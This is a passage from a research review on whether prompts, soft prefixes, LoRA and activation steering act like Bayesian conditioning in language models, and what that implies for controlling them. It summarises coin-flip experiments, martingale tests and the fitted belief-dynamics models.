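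With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on a new task, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on another, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. To check whether the prefix just had too few trainable parameters, Petrov and colleagues trained a four-layer model using LoRA with exactly as many parameters as a prefix of length 12. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix reached 0%.

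The success with sorting and adding is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the second limit. A Bayesian mixture of the four pretraining tasks gives their combination no weight, yet a prefix produced it. The prefix was soft, so no firm prediction about it follows from the theory, and the network had evidently learned parts it could recombine. "Substantially" therefore has to exclude combinations of known skills, but no one has a general test for which combinations a given network can make. Petrov and colleagues also caution that they mostly studied toy problems, and they leave open how far the restrictions apply to large pretrained models.

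The two arguments are independent. Petrov and colleagues' argument is about attention, which an LSTM does not have, but prefixes also failed on the two-coin target in the LSTM.

### Soft prefixes in untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also tuned prefixes for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no tasks, so it has no prior for a prompt to update. If soft prefixes worked only as evidence, they should have no effect here.

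In the Transformer, six tuned vectors brought predictions close to optimal on the two-coin target, and also on coins of uniformly random bias, where the optimal predictor is Laplace's rule. Other kinds of prefix had little effect. The predictions were good only up to 50 flips, the length used in tuning, and got worse quickly after that. Increasing the prefix to 25 vectors made little difference. Weight tuning did better, and LoRA was again very effective.

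Soft Prompting had very little effect on the untrained LSTM. The tuning loss was still falling slowly when the run ended, so tuning may not have converged, although the researchers doubt that more training would change the outcome. The two architectures behave much alike after pretraining, so the difference between the untrained networks must come from what each can already compute with random weights. A random Transformer apparently contains enough varied computation for six well-chosen vectors to turn it into a rough adaptive predictor. Here the soft prefix acts more like a program for the network's circuits than like evidence, and the Bayesian theory does not describe how much such a prefix can achieve.

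### What a network can express and what conditioning can do

Several theoretical results seem to show that prompts can do much more than the two limits allow. In *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, Wang and Lin (2025) prove that a Transformer of constant size can memorise $n$ input-output pairs, each of sequence length $N$, with a soft prompt whose length grows roughly as $\sqrt{nN}$. In their experiments, Transformers with random weights also memorised finite datasets through prompt tuning alone. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that prompt tuning is universal even for Transformers with one attention layer and one head, meaning that suitable weights and a suitable prompt can together approximate any function in a broad class.

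These results concern what a network can express, so their proofs can use weights chosen for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues, for example, construct a Transformer that uses a single soft vector as a lookup table for the answer to each input. The prefix can then specify any mapping from one input token to one output token without changing the attention pattern. Pretraining on text or coin flips gives no reason to expect such weights. Memorising a finite list is also a different goal from predicting random sequences optimally, so Wang and Lin's theorem does not contradict the two-coin result. Their experiments with random weights fit well with the behaviour of the untrained Transformer.

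But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) shows that prompt tuning is limited when the Transformer's weights are already fixed. For a long enough list of inputs, the share of possible output lists that prompt tuning can approximate falls exponentially with the list's length, no matter how long the prompt is. The exact bound depends on the embedding size and on how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

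Knowing that a good hard prompt exists may be of little help in finding it. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a fixed Transformer and a finite set of queries with required answers. They limit the prompt to a length polynomial in the length of the answers and prove that deciding whether any such prompt achieves a given loss is NP-complete. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but a fast method that found one in every case would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. The proof translates logic puzzles into Transformers and tasks, so that a good prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the decision problem. These are worst-case results, and particular cases can be easy. For an ideal coin predictor, for example, the search only has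 to compare counts of heads and tails.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for some sets of queries, no Transformer can produce every possible set of answers using hard prompts. They note that this is compatible with the theorems on soft prompts, which may use vectors outside the vocabulary. If the answers have a maximum length, a Transformer designed around the queries can produce every possible set with hard prompts too, but this result again depends on choosing the weights.

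A hard prompt can be too short or too long. A prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer goes on. A prompt much longer than the query and answer outweighs the query, so queries with the same length and the same last token get nearly the same answer. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but only in some Transformers.

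Similarly, a long prefix makes a coin predictor respond very little to later flips. This works for a single coin but fails for the two-coin target, because only the flips after the prefix give evidence of which coin is being flipped.

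## What the argument implies for controlling language models

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate to frontier models, the most capable of the day, from coin experiments that took less than six hours in total on a single graphics processor. They expect a soft prefix tuned on enough data to beat both prompt engineering and automatic searches for better wording. They also suggest that developers who now fill a prompt with demonstrations could distil them into one soft prefix, which might guide the model more effectively.

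In the coin experiments, LoRA did about as well as Soft Prompting or better, and it avoids the theoretical limits on prompts. Genewein and colleagues defend prompt tuning on the grounds that weight tuning permanently alters the network and would make it worse on the pretraining distribution, although a developer can keep a copy of the original weights. Models also sometimes generalise better from their context than from what training has stored in their weights. More speculatively, if a soft prefix tuned for one model also worked in others, a single tuning run could serve them all.

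Genewein and colleagues caution that the Bayesian view cannot explain everything about in-context learning in large models, because limited data, limited model capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs also affect how those models behave. They add that soft prefixes are hard to interpret, even when researchers try to translate the vectors into ordinary tokens. A developer can measure how such a prefix changes the output but cannot read it as an instruction. They also expect a better understanding of prompting to help both attackers, who could write more effective prompts, and developers, who could write system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's input) that resist them better.

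### What conditioning can control

If language models behave like Bayesian predictors, the theory has further consequences for controlling them. These consequences are inferences, and the coin experiments cannot show that they hold for language models.

A prompt selects among behaviours the model has learned and does not remove the others. In the earlier example of a box with a 0.25 coin and a 0.75 coin, a prompt of ten heads makes the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin 59,049 to 1, and the predictor behaves almost as if the 0.25 coin did not exist. Ten tails then bring the odds back to exactly even. Similarly, a prompt that makes a language model write formally does not remove its ability to write casually, which remains in the weights, and a long casual exchange afterwards is evidence for the casual style.

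A longer prompt takes more contrary evidence to override, whether or not the developer would want the model to consider that evidence. The developer therefore has to trade stability against adaptability.

Prompts may also be a poor way to produce a specified mixture of behaviours. Suppose a company wants a model to play an angry customer in half of all conversations and a confused one in the other half, staying in character throughout each conversation. This resembles the two-coin target. Because typical prompts narrow the range of behaviours, the model might favour one character or blend the two. A program that picks a character at random and sends the matching prompt would avoid the problem. Language models may not need this workaround, because their pretraining is far richer than a smooth range of coins and may already contain such mixtures.

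Weight tuning can change the prior itself, so an ideal predictor tuned to two coins would permanently rule out all other coins. A real network is not guaranteed to do this, and it may still show the old behaviour on inputs that were rare in the tuning data.

### Testing whether language models are Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the premise behind these inferences in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their tests use the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The property requires that, given the data so far, the predictor make the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one.

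Laplace's rule shows how this works. After seven heads in ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the predictor generate the eleventh flip itself. If that flip is heads, the probability for the twelfth rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 8/13. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The invented flip contains no information about the coin, so it leaves the prediction unchanged on average, as it should. A model without this property can change its predictions just by generating more data. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a language model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial. If the model lacks the property, its estimate for a patient could depend on the order in which it filled in the others.

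The researchers gave language models data from a known source and had them continue the sequence many times. The data were flips of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, normally distributed numbers, and short patient records in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They checked whether the average of the generated values drifted and whether the statistical link between one value and later ones changed with distance. They ran the same checks on an explicit Bayesian predictor for comparison.

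With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models, with GPT-4 the main exception, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. With 100 generated flips, the models failed more often. On normally distributed numbers with a mean of −1, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even though the continuations were only half as long as the observed data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. In a separate test with a fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly as data was added than a Bayesian predictor's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

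The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues expected such errors to accumulate, so they focused on short continuations and designed their checks to tolerate outliers. The failures on numbers and patient records are harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3. The researchers think this may be due to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The convergence argument covers only the training before instruction tuning.

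A model could also fail these tests and still be Bayesian in a broader sense. For example, if a coin's bias changes at unannounced moments, a predictor that has seen a run of heads should predict heads on the next flip but give heads a probability closer to 1/2 on distant flips, because the bias may have changed by then. These predictions violate the martingale property but are correct for that coin. Text contains many sequences that drift or switch, so it may be reasonable for a language model not to treat a list of numbers as exchangeable. The tests therefore count against the claim that these models treat simple independent data as a statistician would. They are weaker evidence on whether the models approximate a Bayesian mixture over all their pretraining text. The tested models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

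Genewein and colleagues present the Bayesian predictor as an ideal that models approach as they improve. The convergence argument supports this only on average over the pretraining data. It does not show how large the gap is, or that the gap also shrinks on unusual prompts, which matter most for control. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for text, so the gap cannot be measured directly.

### Newer theory and tests outside the training distribution

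Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derive a bound on this gap for a simplified Transformer. They study regression, in which the model sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to predict the output $f$ for a new input. With squared error, the expected error of any predictor $M$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid\text{examples})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

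A better model or more pretraining can reduce the Bayes gap, which is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian predictor's. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the Bayesian predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

Despite the paper's title, this identity does not prove that any model is Bayesian. It holds for every predictor, including one that ignores the prompt and has a huge Bayes gap. The stronger result is an upper bound on the gap after pretraining on $N$ prompts with $p$ examples each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

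$$m^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N}$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of an example and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. The gap therefore vanishes if the network grows and the pretraining data grow faster. The proof assumes that examples are independent given the task and that inputs are bounded. It also requires an attention layer that gives every example equal weight, whereas attention in a language model depends on the content of the input.

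Wakayama and Suzuki also trained GPT-2-style networks, which use ordinary attention, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks. A formula based on the bound accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas with only $N$ or only $p$ accounted for 3% or less. About three examples were often enough for a network to identify the type of task. In theory, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on how distinct the types are. If language models identify behaviours as quickly, a few lines of later input could outweigh a short prompt.

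In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on regression tasks. The input began with 20 datasets whose tasks all came from one prior, followed by the target dataset, so the prefix indicated which prior to use. On priors like those in training, the predictions nearly matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian method, which first infers the prior and then the task. They were also much closer to those of a predictor given the true prior than to those of one that treated the prefix as extra target data, which shows that the network did not simply pool all the data.

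The researchers then tested priors with heavier tails, in which extreme tasks are more common. Networks trained only on light-tailed priors still worked when the tails were moderately heavier, but got worse once the tails were so heavy that the prior had no finite variance. The hierarchical Bayesian method, given the same restricted assumptions, failed in almost the same places, so these failures are what one would expect of a Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior.

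The results on real temperature data were less reassuring. When training covered the whole of 2019, adding two related datasets as a prefix improved the log loss on test data from −2.02 to −2.33. (The loss can be negative because the predictions are probability densities.) The researchers then trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second. The prefix still seemed to help on validation data from the end of the training period, improving the loss from −1.28 to −2.06, but on the second half of the year it worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. With a design that ignored the order of the datasets in the prefix, the loss worsened only from −0.58 to −0.20. A developer who had checked the prefix only on data from the training period would have chosen to use it, and the predictions would have been much worse in the second half of the year.

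### Prompts and steering as shifts of belief

The regression studies use networks built for the purpose, but in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bayesian model to the behaviour of actual language models. They compared prompts with activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations while it processes an input. To find the vector, they took the average activations for answers that show a certain trait and subtracted the average for answers that do not.

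Their model describes a choice between a target concept, such as a personality trait, and its absence. The "belief" in the concept is the probability that the language model answers in line with it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{concept})}{1-P(\text{concept})}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the log odds before any intervention, $m$ is the strength of steering, $a$ is the effect per unit of steering, and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. If the examples were independent, each would add the same amount of evidence, and the last term would be proportional to $N$. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes each additional example count for less, as earlier studies of long prompts had found.

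An example with invented values shows how suddenly the probability of the target behaviour can change. If $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, with no steering, the probability is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16, and steering that adds 4 moves it to 4. The effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale, so a small change in either can greatly change the probability near the halfway point but has almost no effect far from it.

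The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each set represented a trait or outlook that the models rarely express by default. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, fitted the four constants separately for each set, and predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and observed halfway points was 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlations for the probabilities were 0.97 or 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 in a task where the models had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, but fell to 0.87 for traits the models already tended to express.

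These fits are close, but they cover a narrow range of cases. The equation describes averages over many prompts and a choice between two alternatives. It also holds only for moderate steering, because very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

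The fit also does not show that the networks carry out Bayesian inference, because other mechanisms could produce the same logistic curve with two additive inputs. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because its effect does not depend on the input, but a fixed amount of extra evidence would change the odds in exactly the same way. The equation also departs from the simple Bayesian account by discounting later examples, by an amount estimated from the data. It is still useful for control because it can predict how many examples would switch a model to a different behaviour and how much steering would offset them.

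### Soft prompts compared with weight tuning

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, use published results to rate methods of adapting language models. Three of their criteria bear on control. A method is reversible if a developer can undo it without lasting effects, and precise if it changes the intended behaviour and little else. It generalises if the change carries over to situations not part of the tuning.

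| Method | Reversible | Precise | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Soft prompts | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| LoRA | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Steering by activation differences | Yes | Yes | Mixed |

Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and methods with the same rating can perform very differently. The table still weakens one argument for soft prompts. Genewein and colleagues object that weight tuning permanently alters a model, which is true when a developer overwrites the weights. But LoRA keeps its trained matrices separate, so a developer can remove them as easily as a soft prefix.

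Prompting and prompt tuning usually adapt a model to a whole task, and they make it difficult to control a single aspect of its behaviour precisely. Full fine-tuning is even less precise, because it can make a model lose abilities unrelated to the new task.

The evidence on generalisation is harder to apply. Genewein and colleagues cite several comparisons, including Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, as evidence that in-context learning typically generalises more flexibly than weight tuning. They suggest prompt tuning may therefore have an advantage wherever in-context learning does. Ostermann and colleagues also cite evidence that soft prompts handle a change of domain better than full fine-tuning does.

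However, tuning a soft prefix differs somewhat from in-context learning. Gradient descent compresses the training examples into a few vectors, so the model no longer has the examples in its context and may lose any advantage of having them there. Under the proposal to distil many demonstrations into one soft prefix, the prefix could therefore match the demonstrations on familiar cases but generalise less well to new ones.
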